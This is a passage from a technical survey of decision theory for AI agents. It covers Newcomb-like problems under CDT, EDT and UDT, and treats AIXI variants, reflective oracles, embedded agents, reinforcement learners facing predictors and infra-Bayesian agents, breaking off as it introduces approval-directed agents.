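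What the simulated agent saw also matters, as another commenter pointed out. If she saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left if it looks empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, the predictor almost always leaves that box empty, and an agent who does see a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake. UDT then recommends Right, which costs $100. It recommends Left only if the simulation saw a bomb too. In that version, she can't tell whether she is the simulation, and choosing Left makes sense to protect the real agent from the bomb. But someone who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, would still take Right.

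Even in that version, Bomb differs importantly from the hitchhiker's case. The hitchhiker's policy has already saved his life by the time he has to pay, but the agent looking at the bomb has had no benefit from hers. Elias Schmied describes following such a policy as something like "cooperating with your past self", and the hitchhiker has at least received something in return for cooperating. Demski's calculation shows that almost nobody with the policy of taking Left will ever face a bomb, but it doesn't show that the rare person who does can still gain anything by taking Left.

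### Evidence from the next action or from the whole policy

EDT recommends two-boxing when the boxes are transparent, but a follower of EDT might prefer not to look. She has two choices to make, whether to look and which boxes to take, and it isn't obvious which of them she should treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues found that EDT has two natural extensions to problems of this kind, and that CDT has only one.

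Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the observation that follows and u(e) its utility. Let π be the policy the agent will follow after that. The value of taking action a is:

- Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- Causal: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Each sum is over the possible observations e, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π from there. The rules differ in what the agent treats as evidence about the hidden state, such as the contents of the opaque box. An action-evidential agent uses the past and her next action. A policy-evidential agent also uses actions she has yet to take, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. A causal agent uses only the past. The causal rule doesn't split into action and policy versions,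 because intervening on a later action provides no evidence about the next observation and can't affect it.

Everitt and colleagues also require a policy to be *time-consistent*, which means that after every history it must pick the action that the rule values most at that point. Without this requirement, a policy-evidential agent might try to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. The requirement excludes the plan because she wouldn't carry it out.

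In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is equally likely to be full or empty at the start, and its contents match what she finally takes in 99% of cases. The values in dollars are:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
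| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

By the policy-evidential rule, looking and then taking one box is as good as taking one box without looking. But the first plan isn't time-consistent, because an agent who has seen the contents will take both boxes. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore refuse to look, and take one box. Since looking leads to taking both boxes, an action-evidential agent should be willing to pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and a policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't mind whether she looks.

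The policy of taking one box only if it is full was best in the transparent case above, but here it is worth only $500,500 by every rule, because the predictors differ. The earlier one responded to what Helen would do on seeing a million dollars, whereas here the contents are correlated with what the agent takes. The policy-evidential rule therefore differs from UDT. It treats the future policy as evidence, but it also updates on everything the agent has seen, so it can't recommend leaving $1,000 next to a visible million.

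In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the agent can sign a contract before the prediction. The contract costs $300,000 and makes her pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The causal agent signs because she values signing and then taking one box at $700,000, and taking both boxes without a contract at $501,000. Both evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, which they value at $990,000, so they don't sign.

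The two evidential rules choose differently in an example about a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Half of all agents have it. An agent can first visit a doctor, which has a utility of −4 and cures him if he is infected. Among agents who don't go, 20% of the infected and all of the healthy meet a kitten. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, and being ill has a utility of −10. Of those who meet a kitten, 80% of infected agents pet it, compared with 20% of healthy ones. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence that they were infected.

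An action-evidential agent considering whether to skip the doctor has learned nothing yet about the parasite. He gives a probability of 2/5 to meeting no kitten and falling ill. If he does meet a kitten and doesn't pet it, his chance of being infected is 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

so he pays the 4. A policy-evidential agent also takes into account that he wouldn't pet a kitten if he met one. This changes the probabilities to 10/31 and 21/31, and skipping the doctor is worth

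10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5

so he stays at home. The causal agent sees the doctor, and would pet any kitten he met.

The policy-evidential result depends on a detail of the model. An agent who meets no kitten still has a second action, which has no effect, and the model assigns probability 1/2 to the action his policy prescribes. This halves the weight of the cases in which he is infected and meets no kitten. If he were certain to take the prescribed action, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and he would go. The intended reasoning works better if every agent has a fixed disposition towards kittens, whether or not he meets one. Only 20% of the agents disposed not to pet kittens are infected, so skipping the doctor is worth −2 to them on average. Even then, the decision is strange, because the agent goes without treatment on the basis of how he would behave towards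 an imaginary kitten, and that disposition does nothing to remove the parasite.

The causal rule also depends on how the modeller describes uncertainty. If we attribute the same observable probabilities to chance instead of a hidden state, the evidential values stay the same, but the causal agent starts to choose as the action-evidential agent does. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

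### Two different disagreements

| Case | Best policy | CDT when the time comes | EDT when the time comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Driver who can randomise | Continue with probability 2/3 | The same | The same, if each drive counts once |
| Driver who can't randomise | Continue | No stable choice | Continue |
| Transparent boxes, million in view | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
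| Hitchhiker, once in town | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Bomb, if the simulation saw a bomb too | Left | Right | Right |

CDT and EDT recommend different acts in the ordinary Newcomb problem. They agree in the transparent-box version, the hitchhiker's case and Bomb, where the disagreement is between choosing the best act and following the best policy. So someone who rejects CDT because two-boxers leave with only $1,000 can't fix the problem by switching to EDT. EDT's followers do just as badly when the boxes are transparent, and they are also likely to die in the desert in the hitchhiker's case.

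## Universal agents that predict their own actions

EDT requires an agent to treat its own actions as evidence, which AIXI can't do because it assigns them no probabilities. Several researchers have tried to build universal agents whose hypotheses explain the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. If this worked, a Solomonoff-style model could describe an agent inside the world and any predictor who studies it.

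### An agent made of bits on a tape

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several models that embed an agent, to varying degrees, in the computation that produces its universe. In the most extreme one, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape, and the machine can read, change or erase them like any others.

In this model, Newcomb's predictor is another part of the same computation. At noon it reads Helen's bits, and at one o'clock it writes the bits that represent the opaque box. The machine's rules and starting tape determine what Helen does at two, so specifying both answers the behaviour question. A designer could also ask which starting bits would earn the most. This is broader than the policy question, because the machine can respond to anything about the bits, not only to how they make Helen choose. The model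 gives no way to ask the act question separately.

Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the best bits depend entirely on how the machine treats them, and the model lets the machine treat them in any way.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter make a much smaller change to AIXI. Solomonoff induction can predict any sequence, so they apply it to the whole history of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. Each hypothesis is now a program that generates both. The probability of the next percept is

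ξ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ) = ξ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) / ξ(a₁e₁…aₜ)

An agent that plans with these probabilities is called *joint AIXI*. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that action was more likely. It is therefore an action-evidential agent.

Suppose joint AIXI faces Newcomb's problem with two hypotheses left. In one, the opaque box is already full and the agent takes one box 90% of the time. In the other, the opaque box is already empty and the agent takes one box 10% of the time.

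| Hypothesis | Weight before choosing | Weight given one box | Weight given both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, agent usually takes one | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Empty, agent usually takes both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both $101,000, the same values EDT gives for a predictor with 90% accuracy. AIXI would leave both weights at 0.5, value the acts at $500,000 and $501,000, and take both boxes. Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI can take one box even if all its hypotheses put the events in the right order.

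### Why joint AIXI may fail to learn

Solomonoff's guarantee of accurate prediction applies when one of the hypotheses, which are all programs, generates the sequence. Joint AIXI's percepts may come from one of these programs, but its actions don't, because it chooses them by comparing values calculated from ξ, which no program can calculate exactly.

Since so little is certain about these actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. In their test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1, observes nothing, and gets a reward equal to its output. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint predictor's probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks towards zero. AIXI's mixture does better because the program "copy the action"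 keeps its weight whatever the actions are.

Repeated play of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has the same structure, since the contents of the opaque box match the act every time. But the adversary's sequence can't be computable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. So the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that the agent would fail.

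A small correction called *normalising* restores part of the guarantee. The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop or run for ever without printing anything more. Normalising divides each probability by their total, so 0.6 and 0.2, for example, become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised ξ learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with an element of chance, though the question is open. Without that extension, it would cover a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem but not one who is right 90% of the time. It also concerns only the actions the agent takes, so an agent that always took both boxes might never learn what taking one box pays.

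Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture, which conditions on the action separately within each hypothesis but changes the hypotheses' weights only in response to percepts. It predicts almost as well as the better of AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's, losing at most a constant factor. They describe it as giving some weight to both CDT and EDT, while judging them by CDT's standards. In Newcomb's problem, one of its hypotheses could blend the two in the table. Within that hypothesis, taking one box would still be good news about the contents.

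### Reflective oracles

To predict itself, a universal agent needs a set of hypotheses that includes agents reasoning about that same set. An *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, doesn't provide this on its own. An agent that reasons about programs that use an oracle ordinarily needs a stronger oracle, and an agent that reasons about that agent needs an even stronger one.

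Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in 2015 called a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number q.

The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly q, and this prevents a paradox when a program queries its own output. For example, a program could query whether it outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, so neither answer is wrong.

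Suppose Helen and Newcomb's predictor both have access to a reflective oracle. The predictor asks the oracle what Helen will do and forecasts that. Helen asks it which forecast is more likely and does the opposite. The only consistent result is that both choose at random, so the forecast is right half the time. A reflective oracle allows equally powerful agents to reason about each other without contradiction, but it can't make someone predictable if she is able and determined to outguess the predictor.

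Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used these oracles to build *reflective AIXI*. Its hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, and the agent is itself such a program, so its environments can contain other agents like it. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that a program can approach the answers of some reflective oracle in the limit. Partly for this reason, Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. The main limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program.

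Unlike AIXI, reflective AIXI can represent a predictor that works out exactly what a reflective AIXI will do. But reflective AIXI's actions are still inputs, so in a single round of Newcomb's problem it chooses the same way AIXI does.

### Agents that plan one step ahead

*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one mixture of environments and another mixture of policies that it might be following. The second is its *self-model*. It uses percepts to update the first and its own actions to update the second. It values an action as follows:

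Q(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, e)], summed over the percepts e

Here r is the immediate reward, and V is the expected later reward if the agent keeps behaving as its self-model predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so it optimises only the present step, whereas AIXI also plans all its later actions. As the self-model learns that the agent improves on its predicted behaviour at every step, its forecasts begin to include those improvements. The agent then evaluates each action on the assumption that better choices will follow, and it may come to act as if it planned far ahead.

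This requires the policy mixture to include the agent's actual policy. Catt and colleagues assumed this but gave no example, and later work showed that reflective oracles can provide one. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't treat its act as evidence about what is in the opaque box. It handles a single round of Newcomb's problem the same way reflective AIXI does.

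Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines one-step planning with joint prediction and a reflective oracle. His agent uses the formula above, but takes P(e | h, a) from a single mixture over actions and percepts. Its own policy is among its hypotheses, so its predictions along the path it follows converge on the truth. The mixture also gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the agent never has to divide by zero when considering an action it is nearly certain not to take. But Wyeth hasn't worked out what happens when learning pushes the probability of an action very close to zero.

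He shows that with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's separate mixtures give any history the same probability to within a constant factor. Either agent can therefore learn what the other assumed at the start. This is less reassuring for a single round of Newcomb's problem, where the starting assumptions may determine whether the agent takes one box or two.

The advantage of planning one step ahead is clearest when an agent doesn't fully control what it will do. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can disrupt its circuits and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it plans its later actions and never predicts them. Alluding to Levi's thesis, Wyeth writes, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." The one-step agent can learn from its record that it behaves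 badly in those rooms, and stay out.

### Sink or swim

An example that Wyeth calls "sink or swim" shows the drawback of this approach. An agent wants to reach another island, is an excellent swimmer, and would much rather stay where it is than drown. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself sink. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

A one-step agent may stay on the shore rather than jump into the water and swim to an island, because it isn't sure it will choose to swim after it jumps. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, drowning is worth −100 and staying is worth 0. The agent jumps only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, confident that it will swim. At 90% it stays, so it never gets the evidence that would make it more confident. AIXI avoids this problem because it plans the jump and the swim together. Wyeth sees a trade-off, since an agent built to trust its later self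 in this way couldn't learn that radiation makes it unreliable.

He tried to show that enough self-trust would solve the problem. His theorem was meant to show that, in a deterministic environment, an agent nearly certain to keep following its own rule, by its own estimate, would do almost as well as the best possible policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumed that the agent correctly values actions it wouldn't take, but it may undervalue them. He thinks specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might allow a repair, but he doesn't believe the theorem is true as stated.

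Meulemans and colleagues later proved that an agent such as Self-AIXI, which always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, can fail to approach the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even when one of its hypotheses is true. They avoid this failure by letting the number of steps grow without limit. *A Model-Free Universal AI* reports a proof that Self-AIXI does come close to optimal in the long run, without the assumption that Catt and colleagues needed.

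The two results presumably rely on different conditions. Random exploration could explain the difference, because an agent that sometimes acts at random will learn the results of actions it would otherwise avoid. The main agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* chooses some of its actions at random. Neither result repairs Wyeth's theorem, which was about a joint model and relied on self-trust instead of a growing plan.

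### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues develop joint prediction into a theory of several agents who predict one another. They use the word *universe* for a hypothesis that generates both an agent's actions and its percepts. Their agent updates its weights on universes after every action and every percept, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. When it evaluates a policy, it treats each action as evidence about which universe it is in, starting from the step when it takes that action, so it acts as if its choices decided which universe that is.

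A universe can link the agent to its surroundings without any causal influence between them. To measure the link, Meulemans and colleagues compare the weight w of a policy and an environment together with the weight they would have if they were independent:

S = log [w(policy, environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment))]

For example, suppose an agent's program is 100 bits long and the environment contains another agent with the same program. Describing them separately takes 200 bits, but describing one and adding "the other is the same" takes only a little over 100. A prior that favours short programs therefore gives extra weight to universes with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior contains links of this kind, and that S can be arbitrarily large. Without such links, their agent would behave just like one that treats itself as separate from its environment.

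This makes one-boxing much easier to support than it was for AIXI. AIXI needed a hypothesis in which the contents depended on a later input, which probably took extra code. An embedded agent can instead suppose that the predictor ran a copy of the agent's program, which may be true and simple to describe. Let c be the agent's credence in this, and suppose that the forecast is otherwise independent of the agent's choice. The probability that the opaque box is full is then higher by c given that the agent takes one box than given that it takes two. The agent therefore takes one box when c × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, which means when c is above 0.001. AIXI had the same threshold for its hypothesis T.

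The theory needs a class of universes that includes the agents themselves. Reflective oracles provide one, and Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative called the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers queries about the predictions of a universal mixture whose programs may query those same predictions. It excludes programs that never produce an answer, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary answers. But all agents using it must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

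### Cooperation between twins

Meulemans and colleagues apply the theory to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). The agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation.

The agents don't know that they are identical. Each starts with a credence α that the other has the same policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a large set. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn from this set would have produced the agent's actions so far. Since the two have always acted alike, the credence that they are copies is now

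α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

An agent cooperates when this is above 1/2, because cooperating then makes the other agent's cooperation likely enough to outweigh the extra point from defecting. Suppose α is 0.3, half of all policies defect in the first round, and 40% defect in both of the first two rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Credence that the other is a copy | Next act |
|---|---|---|---|
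| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | Cooperate |

From the third round on, both agents cooperate forever, because each further match makes them more confident that they are copies. If α is too small, they always defect. Their matching actions are still evidence that they are copies, but many independent policies would also have defected every time, so their credence in being copies never reaches 1/2.

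An agent that treats itself as separate from its environment can also learn to cooperate, if it gives the same weight α to an environment that copies its action. It then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other agent to cooperate, whereas the embedded agent cooperates because of a true belief. Meulemans and colleagues add that Occam's razor favours the embedded agent's hypothesis, because a universe with two identical agents is simple to describe, while the copying environment looks ad hoc.

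### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation isn't a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing policy while the others kept theirs. With the other's policy fixed, defecting always pays one point more. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, which has two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its act indicates about the others.
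2. What happens never contradicts those beliefs.

An *embedded equilibrium* also requires the agents to share a rule for what would follow from acts that nobody performs. Mutual cooperation between the twins can satisfy both definitions. Suppose each agent gives a probability of 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. However small ε becomes, an agent that considers defecting expects the other to defect as well, so it compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

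The result depends on how the agent assigns the last ε of probability. If the agent gave it to "I defect and the other cooperates", it would expect 3 from defecting. As long as both cooperate, neither can learn which belief is right. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this freedom makes subjective equilibrium a very weak condition in general environments, where agents are also uncertain about rewards. Any combination of deterministic policies satisfies it for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent that always takes both boxes could believe that taking one would reveal an empty box, and never find out otherwise.

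Meulemans and colleagues suggest active exploration to escape bad equilibria, but independent random exploration would threaten the good ones too. Suppose each twin defects at random in 1% of rounds, using its own coin. Each will learn that its random defections are no evidence of what the other does. Because it keeps performing both acts, its predictions after each act approach the true probabilities, provided the truth is among its hypotheses. Defecting then looks better by one point every time, and cooperation ends.

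The same thing that happened with forced trials in the five-and-ten problem would happen in a repeated Newcomb's problem if the predictor couldn't foresee the agent's random choices. The agents in these models continue to cooperate and one-box because they keep certain beliefs about acts they don't perform.

### Which question these agents answer

A self-model answers part of the behaviour question. If the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses, its predictions of its actions become accurate as it gains experience. Meulemans and colleagues also offer an account of what it means for the agent to have alternatives. The true universe may allow only one action, but the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and it takes each of the other actions in at least one universe that fits its past. They compare this to the philosopher Christian List's distinction between what is physically possible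 and what is possible for an agent. On this account, Helen could have taken one box in the sense that, while deliberating, she hadn't ruled out being in a universe where she does.

This doesn't settle the act question, because the same self-model works with both CDT and EDT. A causal agent could use the same mixture of universes without updating it on the act it is considering. In the example with two hypotheses, it would leave the weights at 0.5 and take both boxes. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential rule partly because it allows cooperation, and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions.

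They also argue that CDT suits only an agent outside the system it is modelling, since an embedded agent's decision is part of the universe's normal course and not an intervention. A causal decision theorist could reply that imagining an intervention is a way to compare acts and doesn't require believing that the real act has no causes. Helen can accept that her brain is part of the physical world and still ask what her choice will affect.

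The policy question comes up when someone chooses the agent's prior or its decision rule. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing an embedded agent's prior can change its policy, and therefore the universe that contains it. A designer who expects a predictor to examine the agent must account for this, but the finished agent takes its prior as given and chooses an act.

The difference matters when the boxes are transparent. Meulemans and colleagues say that their agents achieve something similar to FDT without logical counterfactuals, and this seems right for the twins. But their agents update on everything they observe, so once they see the million, they take both boxes, as EDT recommends.

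## What learning agents do in Newcomb-like environments

No real machine could run the universal agents. Most programs that learn from rewards are much simpler: they try actions, record the reward from each, and come to favour the ones that have brought the highest rewards. Researchers have worked out what some of these programs can learn when a predictor responds to them, and have begun to ask language models what they would do in such problems.

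### Environments that respond to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with a hypothetical company that tests a careful and an aggressive driving style for self-driving cars, choosing one at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, so they treat it the same either way. In the test, careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the extra travel time. The company then sells thousands of careful cars, and people learn that these cars avoid risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take much longer than in the test, and the cars are less safe.

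Bell and colleagues call an environment of this kind a *Newcomblike decision process*. Its rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action the agent takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. With the usual prizes, the average payoffs are:

- One box: 1,000,000 × p
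- Both boxes: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000
- The policy as a whole: 1,000 + 999,000 × p

The best policy is to take one box every round, which earns $1,000,000 a round. But for any fixed policy, including this one, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking only one.

### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate Q(a) of what each action *a* is worth. In a problem with one choice per round, the learner updates its estimate after each reward r:

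new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × r

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. A *softmax* learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is a temperature. At high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly at random, and as β falls it increasingly favors the action with the highest estimate.

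Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only actions that are best given that the policy is being followed. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on and that it eventually takes only actions with the highest estimates. If the policy sometimes chose a worse action, that action would have a lower estimate and the learner would stop taking it. The estimates do become accurate under several standard methods, provided the learner keeps trying every action, its learning rates are suitable and the rewards change smoothly with the policy.

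In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. A learner whose policy converges therefore ends up earning $1,000 a round, $999,000 less than the best policy. A less accurate predictor narrows the gap, but taking both boxes is still the only ratifiable policy.

Experimenting doesn't help because the predictor can't foresee a particular experiment. When a learner that usually takes one box tries both, it finds out what happens to a one-boxer who unexpectedly takes both, not what happens to a regular two-boxer. Forced trials failed for the same reason in the five-and-ten problem.

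The theorem covers only learners that settle, and some may not. For example, suppose an ε-greedy learner experiments in 10% of rounds, keeps a simple average of the payoffs for each action, and has mostly taken one box so far. The opaque box has been full 90% of the time, so the learner's averages are near $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for both. Once the average for both is higher, the learner switches to taking both boxes, and the predictor then usually leaves the opaque box empty. If the learner had tried both boxes 100 times before switching, a single payoff of $1,000 lowers that average to about $892,000, and the learner switches back. It then needs about 800 more trials of both boxes, spread over about 8,000 rounds, before the average for both is higher again.

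This learner never settles, yet takes one box nearly all the time. Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies don't rule this out, because taking both boxes pays far less once the learner adopts it as a policy. If the same learner had started by mostly taking both boxes, it would keep earning little, because it would see average payoffs of about $101,000 for taking both and $100,000 for taking one.

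A learner can also settle on one box if it stops experimenting early enough. Bell and colleagues show that the actions such a learner keeps taking must yield equal rewards, and a learner that takes only one action meets this condition automatically. It never finds out that taking both boxes would yield more, much as agents in some embedded equilibria never test their beliefs.

In another of their examples, even this can't produce the best policy. There are two actions, and p is the probability of the first:

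- First action: 1 − 100 × (p − 1/2)²
- Second action: −100 × (p − 1/2)²

The best policy takes the first action with probability p = 0.505 and gets an average reward of about 0.5 a round. But the first action's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, so a learner that keeps taking both actions can't settle on that policy. Its reward is −24 a round if it settles on the first action and −25 if it settles on the second.

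### Learners that keep changing their minds

The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In *Death in Damascus*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted his policy, and the man will die if they are in the same city. His best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't settle on this policy, because it always takes one of the two actions with high probability.

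Softmax learners can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and escaping is worth 10 in either city. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, for an average payoff of 6.67. In at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds at each of many cooling speeds, the learners reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

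The learners did worse in a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose its moves with the same probabilities as the learner, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Playing rock every time would guarantee a draw. But a learner that usually plays rock finds that paper scores higher, and once it usually plays paper, it finds that scissors scores higher, and so on. In five runs with each type of learner, none settled. The ε-greedy learners went round in cycles that grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that neither type can settle in this game. They did prove that softmax learners fail to settle in a specially built problem with three actions, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. When an agent is near that policy, learning pushes it away.

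### A predictor that responds to the act

These results change if the predictor forecasts each act, including random ones. If the predictor is good, taking one box then pays more on average than taking both, whatever the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem. Any learner that tries both actions often enough will learn to take one box, as AIXI would after enough informative rounds.

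Whether experience teaches an agent to take one box depends on whether the predictor can foresee its experiments. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because someone who has a program's code may know its probabilities without knowing which action it will draw. However, programs usually get their random numbers from a fixed calculation that starts from a number called a seed. A predictor with both the code and the seed could forecast every experiment.

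The result also depends on what the learner evaluates. Bell and colleagues' learners choose a policy but assign values to actions. In other work they describe, the learner assigns values directly to policies and converges on the one with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box.

The theorem about ratifiable policies doesn't support CDT over EDT or FDT, even though it describes learners who end up agreeing with causal decision theorists. These learners compare the rewards of two actions while the policy, and so the forecast, stays the same, and followers of EDT and FDT reject that comparison. The learners' low winnings don't refute CDT either, since a causal decision theorist can explain them as Lewis did. The theorem does show that an agent won't always reach the best policy, however much experience it has.

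Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, draws a more radical conclusion. She thinks philosophers and many AI researchers are confused when they take an agent's model of the world as given and ask only how it should choose. In her view, we can't separate choosing from learning, because a type of model makes sense only together with a method for learning it. The two predictors give her view some support, since a learner's experience depends on which one it faces. But Helen plays only once and already knows the predictor's accuracy, and she still has to choose regardless of how she learned it.

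### Planning for the worst environment

Kosoy helped develop *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents that can't describe the world fully. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI averages over possible environments. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a set of environments without saying how likely each one is. It values a policy π by its result in the worst of them:

V(π) = the lowest expected reward of π in any environment in the set

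It then follows the policy with the highest V. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, a second pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and either probability may change at any time. The agent plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least $0.40 per play. It doesn't switch even if the first machine keeps paying more, because an adversary might be luring it there.

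Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's probability p of taking one box and forecast one box with probability (2R − 1) × p + (1 − R), where R is its accuracy. The average payoff is

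10 × [(2R − 1) × p + (1 − R)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy R is above 0.55, and falls with p when R is below 0.55. At R = 0.9, always taking one box is worth $9 and always taking both is worth $2. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, taking one box when R was above the threshold and both when it was below.

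Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they report no simulated CDT or EDT agent for this problem. They argue instead that CDT would take both boxes, and they acknowledge that EDT would take one, though for what they consider the wrong reason. Their agent was also given the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the predictor's dependence on its policy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Planning for the worst case seems to have contributed nothing, since there was no uncertainty about the environment. Any agent that chose the policy with the highest average payoff would have done the same.

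The comparison with ordinary Bayesian agents comes from a different test. One of two machines pays more often, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally costs the player 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible result was about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with accurate expectations did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations.

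Infra-Bayesian agents also update in an unusual way. When an observation rules out part of the agent's possible future, the agent still counts the reward it expected there, as a fixed amount added to its total. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan, which is also the aim of UDT. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would test this well, but in Aryal and colleagues' version the agent sees nothing before it chooses.

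### When the reward comes from an overseer

A designer can also change what an agent does in Newcomb's problem by changing who scores it and what the scorer sees. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer, who bases the score on how much money she expects there to be. The agent and the overseer may each use EDT or CDT.

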